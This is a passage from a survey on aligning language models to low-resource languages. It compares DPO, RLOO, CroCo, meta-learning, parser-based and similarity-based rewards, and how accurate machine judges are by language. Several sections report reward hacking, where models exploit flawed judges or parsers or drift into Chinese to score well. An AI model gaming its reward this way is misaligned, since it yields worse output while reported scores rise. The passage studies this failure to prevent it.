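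The team translated about 50,000 English prompts into the 22 other languages, and two Cohere models answered each prompt. Command answered in English, and software translated the answer into the target language. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for multilingual use, answered in the target language directly. A Cohere reward model then compared the two answers and rejected the translated one 91% of the time.

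A model trained on these pairs learns to avoid translationese, which it would learn to imitate if it were fine-tuned on the translated answers. The pairs don't isolate the effect of translation, though, because Command R+'s answers may also have better content.

The team compared two training methods, DPO and RLOO. DPO used the fixed pairs. RLOO used only the prompts. Aya 23 generated two new answers to each prompt, and the same reward model scored them. The first mixture of training data had 50,000 English prompts. The second had 10,000 prompts in each of five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese). The third had 50,000 prompts spread over all 23 languages, about 2,200 in each, and the fourth had 10,000 in each language.

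GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with the original Aya 23 on 200 translated prompts per language. The table shows the win and loss percentages, averaged over the 23 languages.

| Training data | DPO wins | DPO losses | RLOO wins | RLOO losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 prompts | 43.3 | 40.6 | 46.4 | 38.9 |
| Five languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8 | 39.1 | 54.4 | 35.8 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 38.0 |
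| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 37.0 |

A win rate below 50% can still be an improvement, because the judge could declare a tie. After English-only RLOO, the model won 46.4% of comparisons with the original and tied 14.7%. A model no better than the original would have won half of the remaining comparisons, or about 42.7% of the total, so the gain is modest. The margin of wins over losses is easier to interpret, and it was 7.5 points after English-only training and 18.6 points after training in five languages with the same number of prompts.

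The languages left out of training gained as much as the others. The model won 46.3% of comparisons in the 22 other languages after English-only RLOO, and 54.9% in the remaining 18 after RLOO in five languages. The difference between these two sets of languages can't explain the gain, because the average over all 23 rose by almost as much.

The averages also imply that the five-language model won about 52.6% of comparisons in the five languages it had trained on, slightly less than in the other 18. Training in a particular language therefore gave that language no visible advantage. The model seems to have learned something general about good answers, and it learned this better from five languages than from English alone. Going from five languages to 23 did not help RLOO further on open-ended questions, but it raised the win rate on news summaries across 15 languages from 65.1% to 70.7%.

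With RLOO, English also benefited from training on other languages. The model trained on 23 languages had only about 2,200 English prompts in its training data, yet it won 53.0% of the English comparisons, compared with 47.5% for the model trained on 50,000 English prompts. With DPO, switching from English to 23-language training lowered the English win rate from 52.0% to 44.5%.

This is the best evidence that preferences transfer, but only the preference training left out the 18 languages. Aya 23 had already learned to write them in pretraining and to follow instructions in them afterwards. The team withheld preference data to simulate a shortage, but text and instruction data were still plentiful. The test prompts also left out anything specific to a culture or a place, so the experiment can't show whether preferences from one country suit people in another.

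Accuracy on standard tests hardly changed. After training, the best RLOO model's score fell from 48.2% to 48.0% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and from 36.6% to 35.1% on school mathematics. The training improved how the model answered but did not add to its knowledge, as one would expect if RLHF reweights answers that a model can already give.

Most runs kept improving until the end of the second pass through the data, but the RLOO run with the most data peaked after half a pass and then got much worse. Dang and colleagues suspect reward hacking. With 23 languages and 230,000 prompts, the model had more opportunities to find answers that the reward model overrated, perhaps in languages that it scored less accurately. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, inaccurate scores in a few languages can spoil training for all of them.

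### Borrowing preferences from English

A team with no comparisons in its own language could let an English-trained model make them. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, found a way to do this without a separate reward model. They rely on the result behind DPO, that a model trained with DPO contains a hidden reward. For an answer y to a request x, this reward is

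r(x, y) = β log (π_DPO(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π_ref is the model before DPO and π_DPO is the model after it. An answer that DPO made more probable gets a positive score, and one that it made less probable gets a negative score. The method uses these scores in four steps.

1. Take a model that has already had DPO in English, and the version from before that training.
2. Pair an English instruction with answers in another language, such as Spanish.
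3. Score each answer with the formula, and label the pairs as chosen and rejected.
4. Run DPO on the labelled pairs, then repeat the process with the improved model.

If DPO in English doubles the probability of one Spanish answer and halves that of another, the first becomes the chosen answer, even though nobody has compared Spanish answers. The instruction stays in English, so only the answer is in the model's weaker language.

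Two rounds of this training raised Llama 3's average win rate by 12.72 points on X-AlpacaEval, a multilingual test in which a language model judges open-ended answers. After a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers, the gain was 5.97 points, so more than half of the apparent improvement may have come from length. The experiment also only simulated a shortage of data, since its training languages include German, French and Spanish, which Llama 3 already wrote fluently. For Kamba, the scores would mean little unless the English-trained model understood Kamba answers.

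Language imbalance driven rewarding, an earlier method from the same team presented at ICLR 2025, uses the gap in a model's ability between languages as the reward. The model answers a request in both English and a weaker language. Because its English is better, the English answer is translated into the weaker language and used as the chosen answer in training. The answer the model wrote directly in the weaker language is the rejected one.

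This is almost the reverse of what Dang and colleagues did, because their reward model nearly always rejected the translated answer. Both choices can be right, because translation helps if it loses less quality than the model would lose by writing in the language itself. Command R+ wrote well in all 23 languages, so translating another model's English gave worse answers. A model that writes poor Slovak may do better to compose its answer in English first, as the smaller Llama model did in the experiments of Krasnodębska and colleagues. For a language such as Igbo, both losses may be large.

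### Learning from a model's own answers

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, instead used a separate reward model trained only on English comparisons, to test whether it could rank a model's own answers in other languages well enough for DPO. The method, CroCo, starts with 20,000 English instructions, machine-translated into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The model being trained generates 64 answers to each prompt, or 1.28 million per language, and the reward model scores them all.

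For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is the answer whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average. If the scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 6, the rejected answer is the one scoring nearest to −7. Earlier work in English had found that such an answer is more useful for training than the worst one. It is clearly weaker than the chosen answer but still a recognisable attempt at the task.

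An English-trained reward model can work here because DPO needs only the order of the two answers. If the model scored every Danish answer three points too low, it would still rank them correctly. In the multilingual version of the method, the two answers in a pair can be in different languages, and the same error would then bias the comparison. The average scores for EuroLLM's answers differed by less than a point between languages, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 6 within each language.

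Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B, a nine-billion-parameter European model, and a three-billion-parameter Aya model from Cohere. Two open language models then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original on almost 500 prompts per language, and the team corrected the win rates for length. A tie counted as half a win, so 50% means no change. With a Qwen model as judge, the trained EuroLLM's win rate ranged from 53.8% in Danish to 58.4% in Dutch, and the trained Aya model's ranged from 55.5% in English to 66.3% in Dutch.

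The improvement was smaller with the second judge, a Mistral model. EuroLLM's win rates fell to between 51.1% and 56.9%, and the smaller model's fell to just below 50% in Danish and English. The Qwen judge may share some preferences with the reward model, which is based on another Qwen model. However, Zhang and colleagues found the Mistral judge less accurate on a separate test, and no human evaluators checked the answers.

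Multilingual DPO changed EuroLLM's average score on standard tests of reading, knowledge and grammar only slightly, by between −1.3 points in Italian and +1.2 in German. Further instruction tuning on the translated examples lowered the scores by between 3.8 and 9.9 points. EuroLLM could already follow instructions, so training it to imitate translated answers probably made its answers worse. DPO instead trained it to favour some of its own answers over others.

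The same tests provide some evidence of transfer from English. Training on English pairs alone raised EuroLLM's score by an average of 0.4 points in the six other languages, compared with 0.9 for separate training in each language. Italian, which had only three test sets, accounts for the whole difference. Without it, the English pairs did slightly better, at 0.6 points compared with 0.3. Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which the team left out of the multilingual training, gained 0.2 to 0.5 points.

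Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh are the closest the experiment comes to real scarcity. The team trained EuroLLM separately in each language on translated prompts, and it beat its original version in all four. Comparisons in these languages are rare, and the languages have less text than Danish or Dutch. But translation software supports all four, and Irish and Maltese are official EU languages with a steady supply of translated law. A method that works in Maltese could still fail in a language that neither the translation software nor the reward model handles well.

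### Starting from a hundred comparisons

Some speakers of a language may be able to compare a few answers but not thousands. At five minutes each, one person could make 100 comparisons in a little over eight hours. Ordinary DPO learns very little from so few comparisons. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model in other languages first so that 100 comparisons would be enough.

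Ordinary multilingual training looks for weights that do well in the training languages straight away. Meta-learning looks for weights that do well after a short period of further training in one language. If L is the DPO loss in a language and θ stands for the model's weights, the method minimises

average over languages of L(θ − α∇L(θ))

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step of size α moves θ in the opposite direction, to θ − α∇L(θ).

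1. Pick a language, such as Spanish, and take a trial step on a few Spanish comparisons.
2. Measure the loss on other Spanish comparisons after that step.
3. Change the original weights so that the loss after such a step would be lower.
4. Repeat with other languages, then train the resulting model on the 100 comparisons in the target language.

The paper also uses the idea in RLHF to prepare the reward model. The control is a model trained on the same multilingual data with α set to zero, which removes the trial step and leaves ordinary multilingual training.

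The table shows results for the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. Each figure is the percentage of 1,000 prompts on which the trained model beat the untrained one. The earlier training used four Romance languages, including Spanish and Italian, and the last step used 100 comparisons in the target language.

| Target language | DPO on 100 comparisons only | Multilingual training first | Meta-learning first |
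|---|---|---|---|
| French | 53.8 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| Arabic | 53.7 | 61.1 | 75.4 |
| Slovak | 64.0 | 70.0 | 79.7 |
| Indonesian | 49.0 | 63.6 | 76.9 |
| Malayalam | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.0 |
| Kannada | 59.3 | 57.4 | 78.4 |

Meta-learning barely improved on ordinary multilingual training in French, which is closely related to the training languages, but it helped a lot in the five unrelated languages. The largest gain was in Indonesian, where meta-learning raised the RLHF win rate from 48.7% to 82.1%.

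The results for BLOOM, with 7.1 billion parameters, give a rough idea of how many comparisons the preparation can replace.

| Target language | DPO, 100 comparisons | Meta-learning, then 100 | DPO, 8,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 52.1 | 59.9 | 64.9 |
| Catalan | 50.4 | 55.9 | 59.5 |
| Romanian | 57.3 | 62.8 | 59.1 |

Preparing the model in other languages helped most when there were few comparisons. In French and Catalan, it closed about three-fifths of the performance gap between 100 comparisons and 8,000. In Romanian, the prepared model did better with 100 comparisons than ordinary DPO did with 8,000. With 40,000 comparisons, the advantage shrank or disappeared, and ordinary multilingual training did better in all three languages.

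The source languages did not have to resemble the target. With French as the target, BLOOM did about as well after meta-learning on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi as after meta-learning on Romance languages. Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada together also worked about as well. This agrees with the Aya 23 finding that preferences are largely general across languages.

These figures warrant considerable caution. The team simulated scarcity by drawing 100 comparisons from Okapi's sets of more than 40,000 per language. ChatGPT had ranked the answers in those sets after translating them into English. The judge was a reward model trained on the same rankings, and no native speaker took part at any stage. The reward model's scores can show that a model has learned ChatGPT's preferences, but they may miss clumsy Kannada, as the rankings did.

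A high win rate also means little if the starting model is very weak. Lin and colleagues give the example of a Romanian request for three marketing strategies. The untrained Gemma model replied in English, mostly with questions. After meta-learning and 100 Romanian comparisons, it suggested newsletters and online promotion, but in broken Romanian with basic agreement errors. This model's length-corrected win rate in Romanian was about 79%. It had learned to answer in the right language and stay on topic, but not to write correct sentences.

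Malayalam and Kannada, the two languages in the study with the least text, were used as targets only for the smallest model. However, the computing requirements would suit a small team. Preparing BLOOM took 23 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and adapting it to a new language took half an hour. One laboratory could prepare the model and publish the weights for others to adapt.

### Whether the training has to be online

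The studies seem to disagree about online training, which generates and scores answers as it goes. Dang and colleagues found that online RLOO beat offline DPO with every mixture of languages. Zhang and colleagues found that offline DPO worked but an online version gained almost nothing.

The source of the answers explains much of the conflict. In the Aya 23 experiment, the DPO pairs came from Command and Command R+, so they were off-policy, while RLOO used Aya 23's own answers. RLOO therefore had two advantages, online training and on-policy data, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. CroCo separates the two by training offline on the model's own answers, all of which the team collects and scores before training.

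Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM on answers from the smaller Aya model, with everything else unchanged. On the standard tests, multilingual DPO raised EuroLLM's average over seven languages by 0.4 points with its own answers and by 0.2 points with Aya's. This small difference supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that on-policy data is essential. Answer quality may also explain part of the difference, because Aya's answers had lower average rewards.

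The failure of online DPO is less surprising than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues tried it only in Danish, with 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, and measured it on the standard tests. It stayed within 0.2 points of the original model, while the offline version gained about 0.6. They call the result suggestive. RLOO did not improve Aya 23's scores on standard tests either. Its gains appeared when a judge compared open-ended answers, and nobody tested CroCo's online version that way.

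They blame the separate reward model, whose errors an online learner can increasingly exploit as training goes on. This can't be the whole explanation, because RLOO also used a separate reward model and did well in three of its four runs. It does fit the fourth and largest run, which deteriorated after half a pass. Online training probably helps more when the reward model is reliable and does more harm when it is not.

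For a team working in Igbo, offline training on the model's own answers looks like the safer choice. The team could sample two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, ask speakers which is better, and run DPO on the results. The comparisons would lose some of their value whenever the team switched models, because the answers would no longer be the model's own. CroCo avoids this by scoring again with a reward model. It scores 1.28 million answers per language, more than any group of speakers could judge. But the reward model has to work in the language, and the one Shen and colleagues trained did no better than chance in their lower-resource group, which included Igbo.

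## Feedback when no native speaker has labelled answers

Most teams working on a smaller language have no answer comparisons made by its speakers, so they use software to compare answers. This judge can be a reward model trained on English comparisons, a general language model with scoring instructions, or a grammar checker. How much a model can learn from the judge depends on how many mistakes it makes and whether they follow a pattern.

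### How much a model can learn from a weak judge

Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers with probability p and makes its mistakes at random. A wrong label pushes the model in the wrong direction about as hard as a right label pushes it in the right one, so each mistake cancels one correct judgement. As a share of what a perfect judge would provide, the net signal is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

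This holds exactly at the start of DPO, because swapping the labels on a pair reverses the direction of the pair's effect without changing the effect's size. The last column of the table assumes that the data needed grows with 1/(2p − 1)², the usual rule for random label errors.

| Judge's accuracy | Right labels per 100 | Wrong labels per 100 | Net signal | Data needed, compared with a perfect judge |
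|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 80 | 1.6 times |
| 63% | 63 | 37 | 26 | 15 times |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 | No amount is enough |

The two lower accuracies are roughly those of Shen and colleagues' reward model in their higher-resource and lower-resource languages. A team could make up for the lower accuracy in the higher-resource languages with more comparisons, which a machine judge produces cheaply, but could not do so in the lower-resource languages.

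Judges can do little better than chance in languages with plenty of training data too. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests them on 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts in which neither text has an advantage in grammar, facts or length. Standard reward models picked the text that people preferred 52.7% of the time, or about 5 more right choices than wrong ones per 100 pairs. The choice between such texts is largely a matter of style and taste, so a judge that does well on ordinary tests may still be nearly useless for teaching a model to write well.

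Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones. Suppose two judges of Igbo answers are each right 90% of the time. The first makes its mistakes at random. The second is wrong only in the 10% of pairs where the answers differ in whether they mix English words into the Igbo, because it always picks the mixed answer. The first judge's labels still train the model to avoid mixing, with a signal 80% as strong as perfect labels would give (90% right minus 10% wrong). The second judge's labels train the model to mix, with a signal at full strength in the wrong direction, and more data reinforces the mistake.

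Online training makes the problem worse. As the model writes more mixed answers, more of the pairs are of the kind the judge gets wrong, so the judge's accuracy drops below 90% even though the judge has not changed. The result is reward hacking, where the model's reward keeps rising while its Igbo gets worse.

### Judges' accuracy by language

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench*, the standard test of reward models outside English. They used Google Translate to put about 2,900 English examples into 23 languages, then had people check the translations and removed examples with serious errors or concepts specific to English. Each example has a request, a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model's score is the percentage of examples in which it picks the better answer.

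| Judge | Type | Average | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted language model | 83.5 | French, 85.2 | Persian, 81.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompted language model | 76.6 | Dutch and Portuguese, 77.8 | Korean, 74.3 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Trained reward model | 76.2 | Spanish, 79.8 | Hebrew, 64.0 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Trained reward model | 70.5 | Portuguese, 75.5 | Greek, 60.5 |
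| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Hidden reward from DPO | 68.1 | German, 73.6 | Persian, 57.5 |

Gemma and the URM reward model have almost the same average score, but across languages Gemma's scores vary by less than four points and the URM model's by almost 16. The URM model would provide a net signal of 60 in Spanish and only 28 in Hebrew if its mistakes were random. Among all the models tested, scores were an average of 3% lower than in English for prompted language models and more than 8% lower for the other two types. The URM model's score fell most on ordinary chat, by 20.8 points, compared with 6.6 on reasoning.

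All these languages have far more text than Igbo or Kamba, so the figures are probably too optimistic for most of the world's languages. *mR3* (2025), a project to train reward models for many languages, also describes existing reward models as weaker outside English.

A judge can rank pairs of answers accurately and still score some languages systematically higher than others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same requests and answers in 23 languages and compared the scores. The judges tended to score the same content higher in languages with less text on the web. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic came near the top, and English, French and Italian near the bottom. On safety examples, one reward model ordered 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. But with the same cut-off score for both languages, it accepted 23% of the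 English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

This bias harms some training methods more than others. In DPO, RLOO and GRPO, a bonus shared by all the answers being compared cancels out, as with CroCo's reward model. But if the answers are in different languages, training could reward a model for switching from English to Hindi, a risk that Zhou and colleagues also raise. Filtering training data with a single cut-off would also let through more bad text in the smaller language. The judges gave higher scores to text that was harder for them to predict, but this explained only part of the bias.

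There is less evidence from African languages, and most of it is less favourable to AI judges. In *TukaBench* (2026), a test of safety in African languages, AI judges agreed with people 80% of the time in Swahili but less than 60% of the time in Yoruba and Igbo. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compares native speakers' scores for language-teaching answers in ten African languages with those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The speakers usually gave higher scores than the model, and the two differed more in Yoruba and Zulu than in Amharic, Somali and Oromo. These results don't conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who compared scores between languages, not with people's scores. But they mean that a team can't correct a judge simply by lowering all its scores in smaller languages.

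The wording of the judge's instructions also affects scores unpredictably. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) used nine kinds of instructions to have four open models score texts from 1 to 5. The texts were in 27 languages, including Igbo, Wolof and 16 other low-resource African languages. Writing the instructions in the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points and lowered the average score Aya Expanse, a Cohere model, gave to the same texts by 0.32.

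Mehrabi and colleagues then ranked the kinds of instructions by the scores they produced. The four judges' rankings had an average correlation of 0.46 for translations into large European languages and 0.04 for the low-resource group. This shows that instructions chosen with one judge in English are a poor guide to what another judge will do in Igbo, though the correlations don't measure whether the judges prefer the same answers.

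Strong general models seem to be the safest choice. *AfriGuard* (2026) tests safety classifiers, models built only to flag harmful text, in ten African languages. The classifiers did much worse on the African originals than on English translations, while strong general models kept much of their accuracy. Prompted models had a similar advantage in M-RewardBench.

Few researchers have studied the question. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts 650 papers on AI judges in the main archive of computational linguistics, but only 33 of them use such judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Many of the 33 rely on a single judge and trust it too much.

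One speaker can do a basic check of a judge in about a working day. If the speaker compares 100 pairs of answers, a judge that picks at random will agree with the speaker on about 50, give or take 5, and a judge with 63% accuracy will agree on about 63. The disagreements can also reveal a pattern, such as a preference for English words.

A team with no speaker available can at least train a second model on random rewards for comparison. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) did this in Greek in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, using rewards that software could check. The real reward cut the share of answers that ignored the requested format from 24% to 2.5%, and the random reward did not. A judge that does no better than random rewards probably has an accuracy close to 50%. The comparison needs several runs, because changing only the random seed moved the accuracy of one of their instruction-tuned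 models by 7.7 points.

### A judge that reads Norwegian better than it writes it

A judge model can recognise a good answer in a language it doesn't write well. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, used this to train a Norwegian assistant without any Norwegian instruction data. They started from NorMistral 11B, which is Mistral Nemo with continued pretraining on Norwegian, and trained it in two stages.

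1. The model went once through LIMA's 1,000 English examples, which taught it to respond to requests.
2. It then wrote eight answers to each of a set of Norwegian prompts, machine-translated from an English dataset called No Robots. A judge scored the answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and brevity, and online training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

The judge was the company's own instruction-tuned version of Mistral Nemo 12B, which writes clumsy Norwegian. It was given the original English answer from the dataset, which made judging easier. The reward did not measure fluency. The model being trained was already fluent, and its training included no translated answers from which it could learn translationese.

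Samuel and colleagues compared the result with the same NorMistral given ordinary instruction tuning on translated No Robots answers, and with Mistral Nemo itself, as an example of multilingual fine-tuning. Five native speakers compared pairs of the models' answers to 100 prompts and said which was more fluent. The table shows how often the first model in each pair beat the second, with a tie counting as half a win.

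| First model | Second model | First model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own outputs | Tuned on translated answers | 67.5% |
| Trained on its own outputs | Mistral Nemo | 91.8% |
| Tuned on translated answers | Mistral Nemo | 87.5% |

The model trained on its own outputs had an average win rate of 79.7% against the other two models, compared with 60.0% for the model tuned on translations and 10.3% for Mistral Nemo.

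The 67.5% is the most informative figure, because those two models differ only in their fine-tuning. The speakers judged about a third of these pairs equally fluent, so the model trained on its own outputs won roughly half of all the pairs and lost about a sixth. Mistral Nemo's low score is weaker evidence about multilingual fine-tuning, because that model also lacked the continued pretraining on Norwegian. The speakers rated only fluency, so the results don't show which model was more helpful.

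The team repeated the training with eight different judges and measured fluency with a scoring model, which matched the speakers' clear preferences 85.5% of the time. The judges' own fluency scores ranged from 39.0 to 84.2 out of 100, but the models trained with them all scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The model trained with the least fluent judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, scored 93.1.

All eight judges, however, did well on a Norwegian reading test, answering between 86.4% and 92.0% of questions correctly. The experiment shows that a judge can give useful feedback for training even if it writes the language badly, but it leaves open how well the judge must read it. A judge might both read and write Igbo or Kamba badly.

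Translating even LIMA's 1,000 examples into Norwegian for the first stage lowered the final fluency score to 91.0, from 94.2 with the English originals. The quality of the translation software mattered more in ordinary instruction tuning. Answers translated by the best model, which has 73 billion parameters, led to a fluency score of 85.7, compared with 75.5 for a small version of Meta's No Language Left Behind model. Languages with poor translation software might therefore gain even more from this method than Norwegian did, provided they have a fluent model to start from.

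### Grammar parsers as judges

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and some parsers find no valid structure when a sentence has a mistake. Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026), in *SAGA*, turn this into a preference. Their method, score-weighted adaptive generation alignment (SAGA), gives a model the first few words of a sentence and has it write 8 or 16 continuations. The parser helps to score them, and the team trains the model with DPO on pairs whose scores are far enough apart. For Icelandic, the reward is

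R = 0.8 · (0.5 + 0.5 · c · s) + 0.2 · m

where c is the share of sentences that parse, s is the average quality of the parses on a scale from 0 to 1, and m measures how varied the words are. A continuation with no valid sentence gets −1. If everything parses, with s = 0.6 and m = 0.9, the reward is 0.82.

The variety term keeps the model from satisfying the parser with short, repetitive sentences. When the team removed it in Danish, the parser that supplied the reward still accepted 98.5% of continuations, but the gap between its results and those of an independent parser more than doubled. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary Danish.

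The main experiments use GPT-SW3, a small model trained largely on Nordic languages. For Icelandic, the parser Greynir supplied the reward. The team checked the results with a second parser, Stanza, which was trained on different texts and never supplied a reward. The table shows the percentage of continuations with at least one valid sentence.

| Icelandic training | Greynir, the reward parser | Stanza, the independent parser |
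|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 75.8 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 59.7 | 76.5 |
| GRPO, online | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Score-conditioned DPO, online | 82.7 | 71.8 |
| SAGA, one pass | 88.7 | 80.3 |
| SAGA, two passes | 85.4 | 72.0 |

Both online methods raised success on Greynir and lowered it on Stanza, which Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues treat as a sign of reward hacking. One pass of SAGA, which works offline, improved both. But a second pass left the Greynir score well above the starting model's and the Stanza score below it. Two of the five score-gap thresholds that the team tried in a separate test produced the same pattern. These results suggest that working offline does not by itself prevent reward hacking.

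The team used the independent parser to choose the threshold and the number of passes, so it was not fully independent either. Over three runs, the gain on Stanza averaged 3.3 points, less than the 4.5 in the table. With 400 test prompts, chance alone can easily move a score by two points, so GRPO's one-point drop is weak evidence of a real decline.

Native speakers provide a better test. Three speakers compared each of 43 pairs of Icelandic continuations. They preferred SAGA's 83 times and the original model's 21 times, with 25 ties, so SAGA won 80% of the judgements that were not ties, or 74% if each tie counts as half a win. On a five-point scale, the speakers rated SAGA's fluency 0.51 points higher but its grammar only 0.01 points higher, although the parser was meant to reward grammar. In Danish, SAGA won 69% of the judgements that were not ties, and speakers noticed improvements in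 both grammar and fluency.

Norwegian speakers showed no clear preference between SAGA's continuations and the original model's. Over 49 pairs, they chose SAGA's 112 times and the original's 102 times, with 80 ties, so SAGA won 52% of the choices that weren't ties. Both continuations came from versions of NorMistral-7B, a different model from the one in the main parser tests. Its Norwegian grammar had already scored 4.7 out of 5 in a separate study before this training, which left little to improve. The training also included an extra fine-tuning step that made results worse when the team tried it on the smaller Norwegian model. The result doesn't prove that SAGA fails in Norwegian, but there is no human evidence that it works there.

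The result for Icelandic would have been less certain with AI judges. On the same 25 pairs, excluding ties, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 chose SAGA 83% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 54% of the time.

SAGA trains a model to finish sentences, so its reward doesn't measure whether an answer is true or even addresses the request. After the Icelandic training, the share of exactly correct answers on a reading test fell from 24.5% to 14.3%. A parser could be a useful part of a reward, but the reward would also need a judge of content.

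### Rewarding closeness to a reference answer

If a good answer already exists for each prompt, software can score new answers by how close they come to it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, did this for Tibetan, with closeness in meaning as the measure. An encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, represents the new answer y and the reference y* as f(y) and f(y*). Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

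s = cos(f(y), f(y*))

The score for meaning is zero up to a threshold τ and rises to 1 for a perfect match:

R_sim = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) otherwise

The full reward adds a check on the language:

R = 1.5 · R_sim + 1.0 · R_lang

Here R_lang is 1 if the answer is in the right script throughout and 0 if it mixes languages. If τ were 0.5, an answer with a similarity of 0.8 would have an R_sim of 0.6 and a reward of 1.9. The reward would fall to 0.9 if the answer mixed Tibetan and Chinese. Unlike the loss in instruction tuning, this reward doesn't penalise a correct answer for using different words from the reference.

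The language check guards against reward hacking. The encoder gives a Chinese sentence and its Tibetan translation similar numbers, so without the check a model can score well while drifting into Chinese. The team saw mixed-language output when they left the check out. When they added BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, to the reward, the similarity of the output fell from 0.72 to 0.62.

The team first used supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples to teach Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to produce usable Tibetan, since reinforcement learning needs some passable answers to reward. They then trained the model with GRPO on the remaining data, with about 90,000 examples for translation between Tibetan and Chinese. They compared the result with the model fine-tuned on only 5,000 examples and with a model given supervised fine-tuning on all the data.

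| Task and measure | SFT on 5,000 examples | SFT, then GRPO | SFT on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU (0 to 1) | 0.395 | 0.452 | 0.601 |
| Translation, similarity in meaning | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-L (0 to 1) | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Headlines, similarity in meaning | 0.577 | 0.640 | 0.650 |

ROUGE-L, like BLEU, measures overlap with the reference. Reinforcement learning improved on the small starting set by 0.057 BLEU in translation and 0.033 ROUGE-L in headlines. But SFT on all the data did better on every measure in the table, including the similarity that the reward was designed to raise. GPT-5.2, the judge, also preferred the translations from SFT on all the data, by 59.2% to 33.5%. For headlines, where many different answers can be good, it preferred the reinforcement-learning version by 51.2% to 35.1%. No Tibetan speaker checked any of these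 results, and nobody has shown how well GPT-5.2 reads Tibetan.

The clearer benefit was that the model forgot less. After the translation training, the reinforcement-learning version scored 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, and the full SFT version scored 41.8. Part of this difference may be because the reinforcement-learning version was trained more gently. SFT went through the data three times with a learning rate 40 times as high.

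For Swahili mathematics, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work in Swahili*, instead rewarded correct final answers and overlap in wording between the Swahili reasoning and a translated reference. They avoided an encoder because a model can learn to exploit one, and they gave no reward to answers in the wrong format. Their best model solved 79.2% of 250 school problems. With the same prompt and strict marking, GPT-4o solved 68.0%, a lower score partly because it often broke the format rules.

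Two native speakers, both members of the team, still preferred GPT-4o's solutions overall, mainly for their clearer explanations and better reasoning. When they preferred the trained model, their most common reason was its better Swahili (12 of 22 cases). Rewarding overlap with a reference seems to have encouraged natural Swahili but not clear explanations, although the team didn't test the parts of the reward separately.

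### How many languages have the ingredients

These methods replace human comparisons with other resources, which are scarce too. Parsers usually learn from treebanks, collections of sentences whose grammar people have annotated. Universal Dependencies, the main international collection, covers more than 150 languages, but many of its treebanks have only a few hundred sentences. Even with a treebank, a language may not have what SAGA needs. The Danish and Norwegian parsers learned from treebanks and often give a sentence with an agreement error the same structure as the correct one. Greynir rejects many such errors in Icelandic because it works from a written grammar, but far fewer languages have a parser like this than have a treebank.

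Some parallel text exists for the 200 languages of Meta's No Language Left Behind project, including Igbo and Kamba. But the Tibetan method needs a lot of it, to train the encoder and to supply a reference for every prompt. A team with 95,000 such pairs could also use them for SFT, which worked better for translation. The method may therefore be better suited to teams that want to protect a model's other languages than to teams that are short of data.

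The Norwegian method needs the least fine-tuning material in the target language, only translated prompts, but it relies most heavily on the pretrained model. HPLT 3.0 has 52 billion tokens of Norwegian, nearly three times what AfirkaLLM collected for 256 languages combined. Nobody has counted the languages that have a fluent open model. As a rough guide, Joshi and colleagues put only 53 of nearly 2,500 languages in the three classes with a strong web presence.

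Lundin and colleagues' results show how much the starting model matters. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and AfriqueQwen-14B, a version with continued pretraining on 20 African languages, on the same Swahili problems with the same reward. AfriqueQwen's score rose from 27.2% to 79.2%, while the instruction-tuned Qwen3's rose from 52.8% to 65.6%.

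## What makes data representative of a language's speakers

Data is representative of a language's speakers if it reflects how they write, what they ask about and how they judge answers. A large dataset may reflect none of these. If all the Hausa in a corpus came from the Bible, doubling it would improve a model's biblical Hausa but teach it little about how people ask for a loan. Similarly, software can replace native speakers as judges only if it chooses the answers they would choose.

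A large dataset can be unrepresentative in four ways:

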